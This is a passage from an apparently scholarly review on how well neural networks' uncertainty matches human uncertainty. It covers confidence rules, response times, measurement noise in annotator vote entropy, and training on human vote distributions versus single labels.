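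People request clarification or make a similar repair about every 84 seconds of conversation, according to a study of several languages cited by Ali and colleagues. But they do not reliably ask when information is missing. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, examined dialogues in which one person describes a clip-art scene and another redraws it. In 2,274 cases, the opening instruction named an object without its size, which the drawer had to choose. Only 23% of the replies contained a clarification question, and 27% of those questions were about size, so drawers asked for the missing detail in about 6% of cases. The uncertainty of a simple drawing model predicted people's questions only slightly better than chance, with an average precision of 0.188 against 0.142.

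*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared the questions asked by humans and language models in building tasks in the game *Minecraft*. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to several things, the human builders almost never asked which was meant. They placed a block and let their partner correct them. Their questions were mostly about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. Language models given the same dialogues asked more often about the ambiguous phrases and less often about the task.

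## Response times and confidence ratings as measures of human uncertainty

Ambiguity labels and vote counts don't record whether people hesitated, since people can all hesitate and then agree, or answer at once and split evenly. Still, doubt and disagreement tend to occur together. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) showed 473 people sets of three photographs and asked them to pick the odd one out. Five people judged each set. Some sets mixed three different categories (coarse), some came from a single category (fine), and some had two photographs from one category and one from another (class boundary). In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, they report that people were slower on sets that divided them, with correlations of 0.325 for coarse sets, 0.364 for fine ones and 0.443 at class boundaries. The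 correlations are imperfect partly because five votes among three options allow only five values of vote entropy (0, 0.500, 0.673, 0.950 and 1.055 nats), whereas response times vary continuously.

### Sixty people and eight digits

People report their doubt directly when they rate their confidence. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes an experiment that collected both confidence ratings and response times. Sixty people saw handwritten digits from 1 to 8, covered in visual noise, for 0.3 seconds each. After choosing a digit, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half of the 480 images had light noise and half had heavy noise. The instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others.

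Everyone saw each image twice, and on average people changed their answer on 36% of the images. So some of the apparent disagreement between people in a vote count would also occur if one person voted several times.

RTNet, the network built for comparison, also gives inconsistent answers. Its weights are probability distributions, and each pass draws a new set of weights, much as MC dropout switches off different units each time. Every pass adds some evidence for each of the eight digits. The first digit whose total reaches a threshold becomes the answer, and the number of passes serves as the response time. Clear images need fewer passes. RTNet changed its answer on 20% of the repeated images, less often than people did.

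### Seven rules for confidence

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used the same data to test how people might turn evidence into confidence. They took RTNet's accumulated evidence at the moment of its answer and applied seven rules to it. Three rules use the evidence itself, where z₁ is the highest total and z₂ the second highest. The other four use probabilities, which the researchers calculated with Bayes' theorem:

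pᵢ = N(z | μᵢ, Σᵢ) / Σⱼ N(z | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

N is a normal distribution fitted to the network's evidence on other images of each digit. These probabilities estimate how often the digit was, for example, a 3 when the evidence was similar, so they differ from softmax outputs. In the table, p_c is the probability of the chosen digit and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up.

| Rule | Confidence | Average AIC points behind the best rule |
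|---|---|---|
| Evidence gap | z₁ − z₂ | 0 |
| Probability above the average of the rest | p_c − average of the other seven | 11.64 |
| Probability gap | p_c − p₂ | 15.66 |
| Negative entropy | Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 22.43 |
| Evidence for the answer alone | z₁ | 58.68 |
| Softmax confidence | highest softmax output | 69.79 |
| Probability of the answer | p_c | 80.59 |

Shekhar and colleagues converted these continuous values into ratings from 1 to 4 using three cut-offs fitted separately for each participant, so one person's 3 can mean the same as another's 4. Averaging raw ratings, as Lan and colleagues did for picture questions, assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way.

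The scores use the Akaike information criterion, AIC = −2 ln L + 2k, where L is the likelihood of a person's responses under the rule and k is the number of fitted values. Lower scores are better, and k is 3 for every rule, so the scores differ only through L. The evidence gap's lead of 11.64 points means that an average participant's responses are about 337 times (e^(11.64/2)) more likely under it than under the second-best rule. That ratio accumulates over 960 responses, so the evidence gap gives each response only about 0.6% more probability on average than that rule does, and about 4% more than the worst rule.

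The ranking also has a problem. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so the second rule in the table reduces to a rescaled version of the last one:

p_c − (1 − p_c)/7 = (8p_c − 1)/7

Both rules rank all answers in the same order of confidence. Because the cut-offs can be adjusted, the two rules should fit the ratings equally well, yet their scores are 69 points apart. The search for the best cut-offs may have failed for one of them, perhaps because many probabilities are close to 1, or the code may differ from the published formulas. An error of that size could also have produced the leads of 12 to 22 points near the top of the table.

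Other results still favour the evidence gap. Shekhar and colleagues compared predicted and actual confidence for each digit, separately for right and wrong answers. The summed squared error was 1.39 for the evidence gap and between 2.04 and 3.40 for the other rules. They also cite an experiment with coloured dots and three or five choices, in which the evidence gap outperformed five of the same rules. Softmax confidence was too high on mistakes. When people misread an easy image, their average confidence was 2.68, while the evidence gap predicted 2.82 and softmax confidence predicted 3.00.

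### How the choice of rule reorders pictures

Suppose a network assigns softmax probabilities to three pictures of a 3. One is smudged so that it could also be an 8, and the other two are faint.

| | Smudged | Very faint | Faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Probability of each other digit | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
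| Probability gap | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Logit gap | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.99 |

Top probability ranks the network's answer for the faint picture as most certain, followed by the smudged one and then the very faint one. Entropy moves the smudged picture to first place because almost all the probability is on two digits. Either gap moves it to last place because those two digits are nearly tied. With only two options, top probability, entropy and both gaps would always give the same order, so two-choice experiments can't distinguish between these rules.

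The same three pictures show why the choice of network metric should take the human measure into account. If people's votes followed the probabilities in the table, vote entropy would be higher for the very faint picture than for the smudged one. If each person's confidence followed the gap, people would feel less sure about the smudged one. Entropy is therefore the natural metric to compare with votes, while the gap may be a better one to compare with confidence ratings. Shekhar and colleagues expect softmax confidence and entropy to be more informative for predicting a network's own mistakes, since both use the evidence for every option.

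Researchers can calculate the logit gap from any published softmax output, because the shared denominator cancels:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁/p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two highest softmax probabilities. Ranking pictures by the logit gap can give a different order than ranking them by confidence, even when the network is nearly certain about all of them. With ten classes, a picture with a softmax confidence of 0.95 has a logit gap between 2.94 and 5.14, depending on how the remaining 0.05 is spread. At a confidence of 0.99, the gap is between 4.60 and 6.79. These ranges overlap, but the entropy ranges for the same two confidences do not. Singh and Pakrashi found that confidence and entropy matched human votes almost equally well, but that result doesn't show how well the logit gap would match them.

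### Fine-tuning on human-like similarity judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues used response times to test whether image models are more uncertain about the odd-one-out choices that take people longer. A model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists measures how similar the photographs are. For each set of three photographs, softmax turns the three pairwise similarities into probabilities that each pair belongs together. The entropy of those probabilities measures the model's uncertainty about the odd one out.

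For the original models, Spearman's correlation between this entropy and response time was between −0.014 and 0.184 on coarse sets, between 0.047 and 0.160 on fine sets, and between 0.208 and 0.432 on class-boundary sets. People also responded fastest to class-boundary sets, with a median of 2.04 seconds, compared with 3.07 for fine sets and 3.25 for coarse ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each type of set, so these differences in median response time can't have produced them.

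Their remedy, *AligNet*, transfers human similarity judgements to a model in three steps:

1. They adjusted a large image model, the teacher, to fit 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from an older experiment. The targets were estimated probabilities for each pair, so the teacher also learned which choices were close. Its agreement with people's answers rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the estimated ceiling is 66.7%.
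2. The teacher then judged ten million new sets of ImageNet photographs.
3. Other models, the students, trained on the teacher's probabilities.

The student's loss on each set is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. A penalty on large changes to the weights helps preserve what the student had already learned.

After this training, the correlations with response time on coarse sets were between 0.479 and 0.506, and they also rose on the other two types. The preprint's supplement gives correlations close to 0.4 on coarse sets and close to 0.5 at class boundaries, so the exact gain on coarse sets is uncertain. Either coarse figure is at least twice the best original result. The training did not use response times, so the models were not simply copying them.

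Training on any good teacher might have had the same effect. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure with the teacher as it was before the adjustment to human answers. This *distillation without alignment* gave lower correlations with response time than AligNet did, for every model and every type of set. For DINOv2, a model trained without labels, it even lowered the correlation on all three types. The models' agreement with the majority of people on coarse sets shows a similar difference:

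| Model | Original | Distillation without alignment | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

ViT-B, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, started near the 33.3% agreement expected from random choices. Almost two thirds of its gain in agreement came from ordinary distillation. For the other two models, most or all of the gain depended on the human judgements.

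A model that picks the odd one out almost at random can hardly be unsure about the same sets as people. Better answers may therefore explain some of the improvement in uncertainty, but they can't explain all of it. On fine sets, DINOv1's correlation with response time rose after AligNet, although its agreement with people stayed at 62.9%. At class boundaries, the original ViT-L agreed with people more often than any other unmodified model (93.7% of the time), but its correlation with response time was weaker than that of most others.

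### What else makes an answer slow

Response time contains more than doubt. In the classical account that Dmochowski and Norcia (2015) describe in *Cortical Components of Reaction-Time during Perceptual Decisions in Humans*, it is a sum of three delays:

response time = time to perceive + time to gather evidence + time to move

In recordings of brain activity during a task with moving dots, three components built up until the response. Only one depended on the strength of the evidence, and the other two probably came from the motor system. Preparation for the movement also overlapped with the gathering of evidence, so subtracting a fixed movement time from the response time would not isolate the decision.

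The time spent gathering evidence depends on caution as well as on the evidence. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* describes models in which the distance to a decision boundary, or threshold, can vary separately from the size of each step towards it. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, the time to gather it is the threshold divided by the rate. A hasty person with a threshold of 3 who gains 2 units per second from a difficult image takes 1.5 seconds, as does a careful person with a threshold of 6 who gains 4 units per second from an easy image.

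In the digit experiment, instructions to hurry shortened response times considerably but lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Confidence barely changed, averaging 3.31 under speed instructions and 3.33 under accuracy instructions, a difference that could be chance. All seven rules wrongly predicted higher confidence under accuracy instructions. The evidence gap rule predicted 3.16 and 3.58, a larger error than three of the other rules made. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear difference in confidence to the complicated task, since earlier studies found that confidence rises when people take more care.

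Differences in caution between blocks also complicate RTNet's best result. Its response times for individual images predicted people's times at 79.6% of the noise ceiling, which is how well the average of the other participants predicts one person's times. But that figure pools the speed and accuracy blocks, and Rafiei and colleagues set the network's threshold at 3 for the speed blocks and 6 for the accuracy blocks. People and the network therefore both slow down in the accuracy blocks, regardless of the image. Within each combination of noise and instruction, RTNet still predicted people's times better than chance.

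Reading time matters most for written questions, such as the quizzes used by Moore and colleagues, who found only sporadic matches between response times and language models' uncertainty. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports a stronger link. A regression that included the entropy of a language model trained on psychology experiments explained 87% of the variance in response times. That figure includes differences between groups of responses, which the regression fitted separately. The same analysis explained 75% when it used the model before this training.

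The odd-one-out task requires no reading, but one habitually slow participant can still distort the average response time for a set that only five people judged. If four people take 2 seconds and the fifth takes 8, the average is 3.2 seconds. Muttenthaler and colleagues used logarithms of the times, which lowers the average in this example to 2.6 seconds, and dropped responses slower than 10 seconds. Participants also could not answer during the first second, which hides differences between the easiest sets.

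These disturbances can't explain the gain from AligNet, because the researchers compared the models with the same human times before and after training. But the gain could come from a feature of the photographs, such as clutter. People take longer to look over cluttered pictures even when the choice is obvious, and a model could become more uncertain about them for reasons unrelated to people's doubt. Confidence ratings for the same sets would help separate slow looking from hesitation over the choice.

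## How much of the gap is measurement error

Accidental clicks, habitually slow participants and small panels of annotators all add noise to human uncertainty scores. This noise lowers the correlation between model and human uncertainty even if a model is unsure about exactly the same items as people. Noise explains little of the gap between models and people on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, but it could explain much more on CIFAR-10H.

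### How noise lowers a correlation

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from noise. If the noise in the human scores is unrelated to the noise in the model's scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between two measures, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*. If the human measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the model score is perfectly reliable, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. Even a model that matched people perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.63.

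Researchers usually estimate human reliability by splitting the annotators into two random halves and correlating the halves' scores. Each half has only half the annotators, so its scores are noisier than those of the full panel. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full panel = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the method to ratings of how safe places look, with about seven ratings per image. The halves had a correlation of 0.356, so the reliability was 0.525 and the highest possible correlation was a little over 0.7. The model's actual correlation with people was 0.262. Dividing by the ceiling raises it to about 0.36, so noise hid part of the match, but most of the gap remained.

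Model scores also contain noise, because retraining a network from different starting weights somewhat changes which items get high uncertainty estimates. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares networks with people's judgements of image authenticity, therefore accounts for the reliability of both the model scores and the human judgements in its ceiling. If the model's reliability in the first example were 0.7 instead of 1, the true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.32.

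The results of Singh and Pakrashi allow a rough estimate of this model noise. On CIFAR-10H, their eight networks' entropies had an average correlation of 0.31 with vote entropy, and averaging the eight entropies raised the correlation to 0.36. On FER+, it rose from 0.46 to 0.57. If the networks are equally good and their noise is independent, these gains imply a reliability of about 0.7 for a single network on CIFAR-10H and 0.6 on FER+. Averaging an unlimited number of such networks would raise the correlations only to about 0.37 and 0.59. Model noise therefore explains little of the gap, and the rest must come from noise in the votes or from real differences between networks and people.

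### Entropy from a handful of votes

Suppose 90% of people would call an animal a deer and 10% would call it a horse. The true vote entropy is 0.325 nats. Three annotators will all agree 73% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 0.637. The average estimate is only 0.17, and neither possible estimate is close to the true value.

The last column of the table shows the correlation a model would reach if its entropies exactly equalled the true ones. The column is based on an invented set of pictures, where people split 90 to 10 on half the pictures and 60 to 40 on the other half.

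| Votes per picture | Chance that a 90-to-10 picture looks unanimous | Its average estimated entropy, in nats | Correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The entropy estimates are too low on average because small samples often miss the minority answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) argues that earlier work on annotator disagreement neglected this bias. The bias makes people look more decisive than they are, so it distorts comparisons of average entropy. The scatter of the estimates around their average is the main source of error in the correlation.

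Real votes give much the same result as the invented ones. Kohli drew small samples from the 100 votes for each ChaosNLI item and compared their entropies with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. These correlations are slightly too high because each sample is part of the 100 votes it is compared with.

Kohli's results also test the attenuation formula. The model trained on majority labels had a correlation of 0.487 with the 100-vote entropies. With 20 votes per item, the formula predicts about 0.487 × 0.85, or 0.41. When Kohli scored the model against 20 held-out annotators, the correlation was 0.425.

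The number of annotators needed depends on the measure. Kohli also trained models on vote shares from small samples. Ten votes gave 91% of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence that all 100 votes gave, but only 74% of the improvement in entropy correlation, which took 20 to 50 votes to level off. The divergence depends mostly on the majority's share, which can be estimated well from a few votes, while entropy also depends on the small shares. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarisation among annotators, likewise found that about 20 annotators per item gave a reasonably reliable estimate and that more added little.

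### Ties at zero

People are unanimous on 35.7% of CIFAR-10H pictures and 28.0% of FER+ faces, so all of these have a vote entropy of zero. A model's entropies almost never tie, and Spearman's coefficient can't reach 1 if only one of the two scores has ties. Six invented pictures show the effect:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
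| Model's entropy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The model never contradicts people about which of two pictures is more ambiguous, yet ρ is 0.94. In a large set where a share t of the items tie at zero and there are no other ties, the highest possible value is

ρ = √(1 − t³)

This gives a limit of 0.98 for CIFAR-10H and 0.99 for FER+. Other ties, such as those between pictures with one dissenter each, lower the limit a little further. Even if all CIFAR-10H pictures fell into three groups of roughly equal size, the limit would be about 0.94, so ties alone can't explain correlations of 0.2 to 0.6.

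The highest correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet was 0.46. Ties could limit the correlation to that value only if about 92% of the photographs shared the same human score.

Ties matter much more when almost every vote is unanimous. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made each of 2,100 yes-or-no scoring decisions about conversations, and they were unanimous on 1,887 (90%). The human uncertainty score has only two values, unanimous and split, so a model whose scores never tie can reach a ρ of at most 0.52, even if it assigns higher uncertainty to every split decision than to every unanimous one.

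Ties on the model's side have the same effect. All eight of Singh and Pakrashi's networks agreed on 83.5% of CIFAR-10H pictures, so their vote entropy could correlate with human vote entropy at no more than about 0.66. The actual correlation was 0.315. On FER+, where the networks agreed less often, the limit was about 0.92 and the actual correlation was 0.421. On both sets, the networks' vote entropy correlated less well with human vote entropy than their averaged entropies did, and on CIFAR-10H ties may fully explain the difference.

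### Narrow ranges and skewed scores

A correlation compares the spread of the items with the scatter around the trend, so it falls when researchers test only similar items. In the following invented data, the model's entropy is always exactly 0.15 above or below people's:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
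| Model's entropy | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Pearson's r is 0.84 for all eight pictures but only 0.60 for either A to D or E to H alone, although the model is equally accurate in each case.

If the trend is a straight line and the scatter stays the same, the correlation in the narrower set is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the spread of human scores in the narrower set divided by their spread in the wider one. Suppose vote entropies on CIFAR-10H are half as spread out as on FER+. A correlation of 0.46, the average for Singh and Pakrashi's networks on FER+, would then shrink to about 0.25, which is lower than the 0.31 they averaged on CIFAR-10H. The formula is for Pearson's coefficient and theirs is Spearman's, so this is only a rough guide, but a narrower range could account for the whole difference between the two sets. A wide range can also inflate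 a correlation, as varying numbers of answer options probably did in the opinion surveys.

ChaosNLI has a restricted range of vote entropy because *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) took from SNLI and MNLI only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The SNLI items had an average vote entropy of 0.80, compared with 0.31 for 100 pilot items on which all five had agreed. (Both figures appear to be in bits, and would be 0.55 and 0.21 in nats.) Adding such clear items would widen the range and probably raise a model's correlation without any change to the model.

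A narrow range of disagreement also lowers reliability, even with many votes. If half the pictures in a set have 2% dissent and the other half 5%, a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.51 with entropies from 50 votes. With the same number of votes, it could reach 0.93 when the pictures divided people 90 to 10 and 60 to 40. The 51 votes per picture in CIFAR-10H therefore do not guarantee reliable scores, because most of its pictures have only a few dissenters.

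When scores are skewed, Pearson's coefficient can also be far higher than Spearman's, as with these five clear pictures and one ambiguous one:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Model's entropy | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Pearson's r is 0.99 because both scores are high for F, which outweighs the other pictures. Spearman's ρ is 0.26 because it gives equal weight to each picture's rank, and the model and people rank the five clear pictures differently. If a system only has to send the most ambiguous pictures to a reviewer, ρ makes this model look worse than it is. The two coefficients nearly agree on ChaosNLI, which has few clear items. Kohli's model trained on majority labels had an r of 0.487 and a ρ of 0.466 there. On CIFAR-10H, where most entropies are close to zero, a study that reports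 only one coefficient leaves out useful information.

### Careless answers and real ambiguity

Careless answers add to sampling error, which would exist even if every annotator took great care. The ten random batches of CIFAR-10N can be used to estimate how common careless answers are. In the batch with the most errors, 25% of individual labels were wrong, compared with 13% in the batch with the fewest. If random clicking caused the whole difference, it would account for about 15% of the labels in the worse batch. In their trial runs, Wei and colleagues had found bots and workers who skipped hard pictures. Workers labelled ten pictures at a time, so one careless worker could spoil the votes on all ten.

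Slips matter less when each picture has many votes. With thousands of annotators, a uniform slip rate would add about the same entropy to every clear picture and leave their order unchanged. With three or ten, some clear pictures get a stray vote by chance and others don't. Correcting for slips, as in the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10H, changes the estimated number of pictures that divide people but doesn't show which pictures those are.

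Deleting stray votes removes genuine minority judgments along with mistakes. Before training on FER+, Barsoum and colleagues discarded rare labels, apparently by setting any emotion with a single vote to zero. If 10% of people would see fear in a face and the rest surprise, ten annotators will cast exactly one vote for fear 39% of the time, and the rule will then make them look unanimous.

Nie and colleagues checked the annotators instead. Workers had to pass a test of five easy items, which 39.9% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI items failed, and then do 10 to 12 practice items with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and workers lost access if they scored below 75% on these checks or got four in a row wrong. Average accuracy on the checks still levelled off at about 92%. An 8% error rate would give a clear item an entropy of at least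 0.40 bits, more than the 0.31 bits that clear items averaged in the pilot. Inattention could therefore explain all the disagreement on clear items, but it falls well short of explaining the 0.80 bits for the items in the data set.

Response times help separate slips from hesitation, because an accidental click should not take longer than a correct one. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, split decisions took nearly one standard deviation longer than unanimous ones, after adjusting for each annotator's usual speed. This suggests that many splits came from hard cases.

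Split-half reliability can't separate uncertainty about an image from other causes of disagreement. Random clicks lower it, but any repeatable disagreement raises it. If a third of people use "automobile" for pickup trucks, each half of a panel will split in about the same way over every pickup, even in a sharp picture. The vote entropy would be reliable but would measure a difference in vocabulary.

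### What noise leaves unexplained

The best evidence on the limits of this explanation comes from ChaosNLI. Nie and colleagues asked a second, entirely separate group to provide 100 new votes for 200 items from each of its three parts. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' answers and compared it with that of nine language models from 2018 to 2020:

| | SNLI | MNLI | AbductiveNLI |
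|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| Closest model | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.213 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.383 | 0.302 | 0.321 |

The distance between the two groups shows how much sampling error and differences between annotators contribute. On every part, even the closest model was more than three times as far from people as the two groups were from each other. On MNLI, no model came closer to people than assigning equal probabilities to all labels did.

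Baan and colleagues found a similar result when they compared RoBERTa with samples of 20 human votes. They drew two samples per item and compared how the distribution errors were spread over the items. The total variation distance between the two sets of errors was 0.022. The distance between one human sample's errors and RoBERTa's was 0.500, meaning that half of RoBERTa's items would need a larger or smaller error to reproduce the human pattern. Temperature scaling reduced this distance only to 0.454.

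The comparison somewhat favours the human samples, because each sample's 20 votes are among the 100 used to score it. If the 20 votes came from new people, the typical error would be about a fifth larger, but still far below RoBERTa's.

Measurement error also explains little of the gap in the entropy correlations. Kohli's figures for small samples imply a reliability of roughly 0.9 for entropies computed from all 100 votes. Correcting for the remaining noise raises the correlation only from 0.487 to about 0.51.

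The correction can be large with fewer votes. If five votes were as reliable elsewhere as Kohli's figures imply for ChaosNLI, the observed correlation could be at most about 0.56. The correlation of 0.2 that recent language models reached on captions and Reddit comments would correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.4. Even a correction of that size would not explain the near-zero result on CIFAR-N. A true correlation of 0.22 would still appear as about 0.10 if the labels were as reliable as three ChaosNLI votes.

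How much of the gap on CIFAR-10H is measurement error is still unknown. If the true correlation were 0.6, the vote entropies would need a reliability of only 0.16 to reduce it to the 0.24 that Mendes and colleagues found. To reduce it to the correlation of 0.36 that Singh and Pakrashi found with averaged entropies, the reliability would also have to be about 0.36. Both reliabilities are possible when most pictures have so few dissenting votes, and neither team reports a split-half estimate. Randomly dividing the 51 votes for each picture into two groups and correlating the groups' entropies would provide one, without any new annotators or networks.

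## Training on single labels and training on human votes

Noise in the votes explains only part of the gap between model and human uncertainty, at least on ChaosNLI. Another likely cause is that most classifiers learn from a single label per example, which leaves out disagreement among the annotators. Several teams have trained networks on the votes instead, and in most of their experiments the correlation between model entropy and vote entropy rose by 0.09 to 0.16.

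### What each target rewards

Classifiers normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a target t and a prediction p is

L = −Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose seven of ten annotators call an animal a deer and three call it a horse. The hard label gives the target (1, 0) and a loss of −ln p, where p is the network's probability for deer. The soft label gives the target (0.7, 0.3) and a loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

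| Probability of deer | Loss with target (1, 0) | Loss with target (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling towards zero as p approaches 1. Softmax never reaches exactly 1, so training can always lower the loss further by widening the gap between the logits. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals the vote entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to the deer logit is p − t. At p = 0.9, training therefore raises the logit with the hard label and lowers it with the soft label.

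### How single labels can teach proportions

This calculation covers a single image, but a network learns from many similar images. Suppose the training set has a hundred such animals, each labelled by one randomly chosen annotator, so that about 70 labels say deer and 30 say horse. If the network can't tell the pictures apart, it must give them all the same p. Its average loss is then −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is the same as the loss for the soft label, so the best prediction is again 0.7. In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) prove more generally that with labels from random annotators, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the distribution of all annotators' labels.

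The argument fails if each label is the majority vote of a large panel, because all hundred pictures would then be labelled deer. The panels of ten behind FER+ are small enough to preserve some of the proportions. The argument also fails if the network memorises individual pictures. A large network can learn that picture 12 is a deer and picture 13 is a horse, which brings its loss close to zero and leaves it nearly certain about both.

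Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show the effect of memorisation on CIFAR-10H. They trained a ResNet18 for 200 passes through the data, giving each picture a single label drawn at random from its human votes. When they drew new labels before every pass, the cross-entropy against the votes on test pictures was 0.503. It rose to 0.546 when they kept each label for 5 passes, 0.605 for 10 passes and 0.669 for 50.

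Most of the harm seems to come from repeating the same label many times in a row, rather than from a shortage of labels. A network that keeps each label for 50 passes sees only four labels per picture. When the researchers took five votes per picture and cycled through them, one per pass, the cross-entropy was lower, at 0.565.

Hard labels worked as well as soft ones, which gave 0.510, when a new label was drawn from each picture's votes on every pass through the training data. The target can be hard at each step, as long as the labels a picture receives over training reflect its votes.

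### The first experiments on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10H votes to train networks on them. They trained eight kinds of image network from scratch on 9,000 of the pictures, once with the official hard labels and once with the vote shares. They tested the networks on a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training set. In the most distant test set, the class "deer" included ibexes and gazelles, and "horse" included zebras.

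Training on human votes instead of single labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant set. It reduced cross-entropy against the official labels by 29% and 38%, respectively. The networks trained on votes were much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues first trained the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and then fine-tuned them with different targets. One alternative was *mixup*, which blends two pictures and their labels. Another gave every picture in a class the same target, the average of the human votes on pictures in that class. The table shows three of the networks' cross-entropy against the human votes on held-out pictures.

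| Fine-tuning target | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Official hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average votes for the class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Each picture's own votes | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One label drawn from the picture's votes per pass | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Even a perfect forecast of the votes would have a cross-entropy equal to the average vote entropy, which is about 0.15 to 0.17 nats on CIFAR-10H. Fine-tuning on hard labels left some loss above this minimum, and training on each picture's own votes removed between half and two thirds of it.

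Some of that improvement may come from a general reduction in overconfidence, which temperature scaling could also have provided. Peterson and colleagues did not use temperature scaling as a baseline. But training on individual votes gave better results than training on class averages, which contain the same total doubt. This suggests that the networks also learned something about particular pictures.

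The evidence for robustness to attack is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers altered each test picture slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, the networks trained on votes had about half the cross-entropy of those trained on single labels. Accuracy improved for five of the eight networks, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Under a stronger attack that repeats the alteration many times, accuracy fell to 0% with single labels and 1% with votes. The networks trained on votes were less confident in their wrong answers.

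### Changes in the entropy correlation

Cross-entropy can improve without changing which items a network is unsure about, so the correlation between network and human entropies is the more direct test of whether networks and people are unsure about the same items. Mendes and colleagues added human votes to their baseline network's training and recalculated its correlations. The table shows their results alongside those of three other teams.

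| Study and data | Trained on single labels | Trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mendes and colleagues, CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Mendes and colleagues, ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, CIFAR-10H | 0.290 | 0.391 |
| Singh and colleagues, part of CIFAR-10H | 0.353 | 0.493 |
| Singh and colleagues, ChaosNLI | 0.130 | 0.284 |
| Kohli, ChaosNLI | 0.487 | 0.643 |
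| Kohli, safety of chatbot conversations | 0.440 | 0.771 |

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report Spearman's coefficient and the others Pearson's.

The results of Mendes and colleagues would mean little if the network had trained on human votes for the same pictures it was tested on. They write that they used "a subset of human annotations" but don't say whether they left those pictures out of the test. For CIFAR-10H, the 80/20 split they describe would keep the training and test pictures separate. Their result also has independent support. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the same type of network with an explicit 80/20 split and found a gain of 0.10, close to the 0.12 that Mendes and colleagues found.

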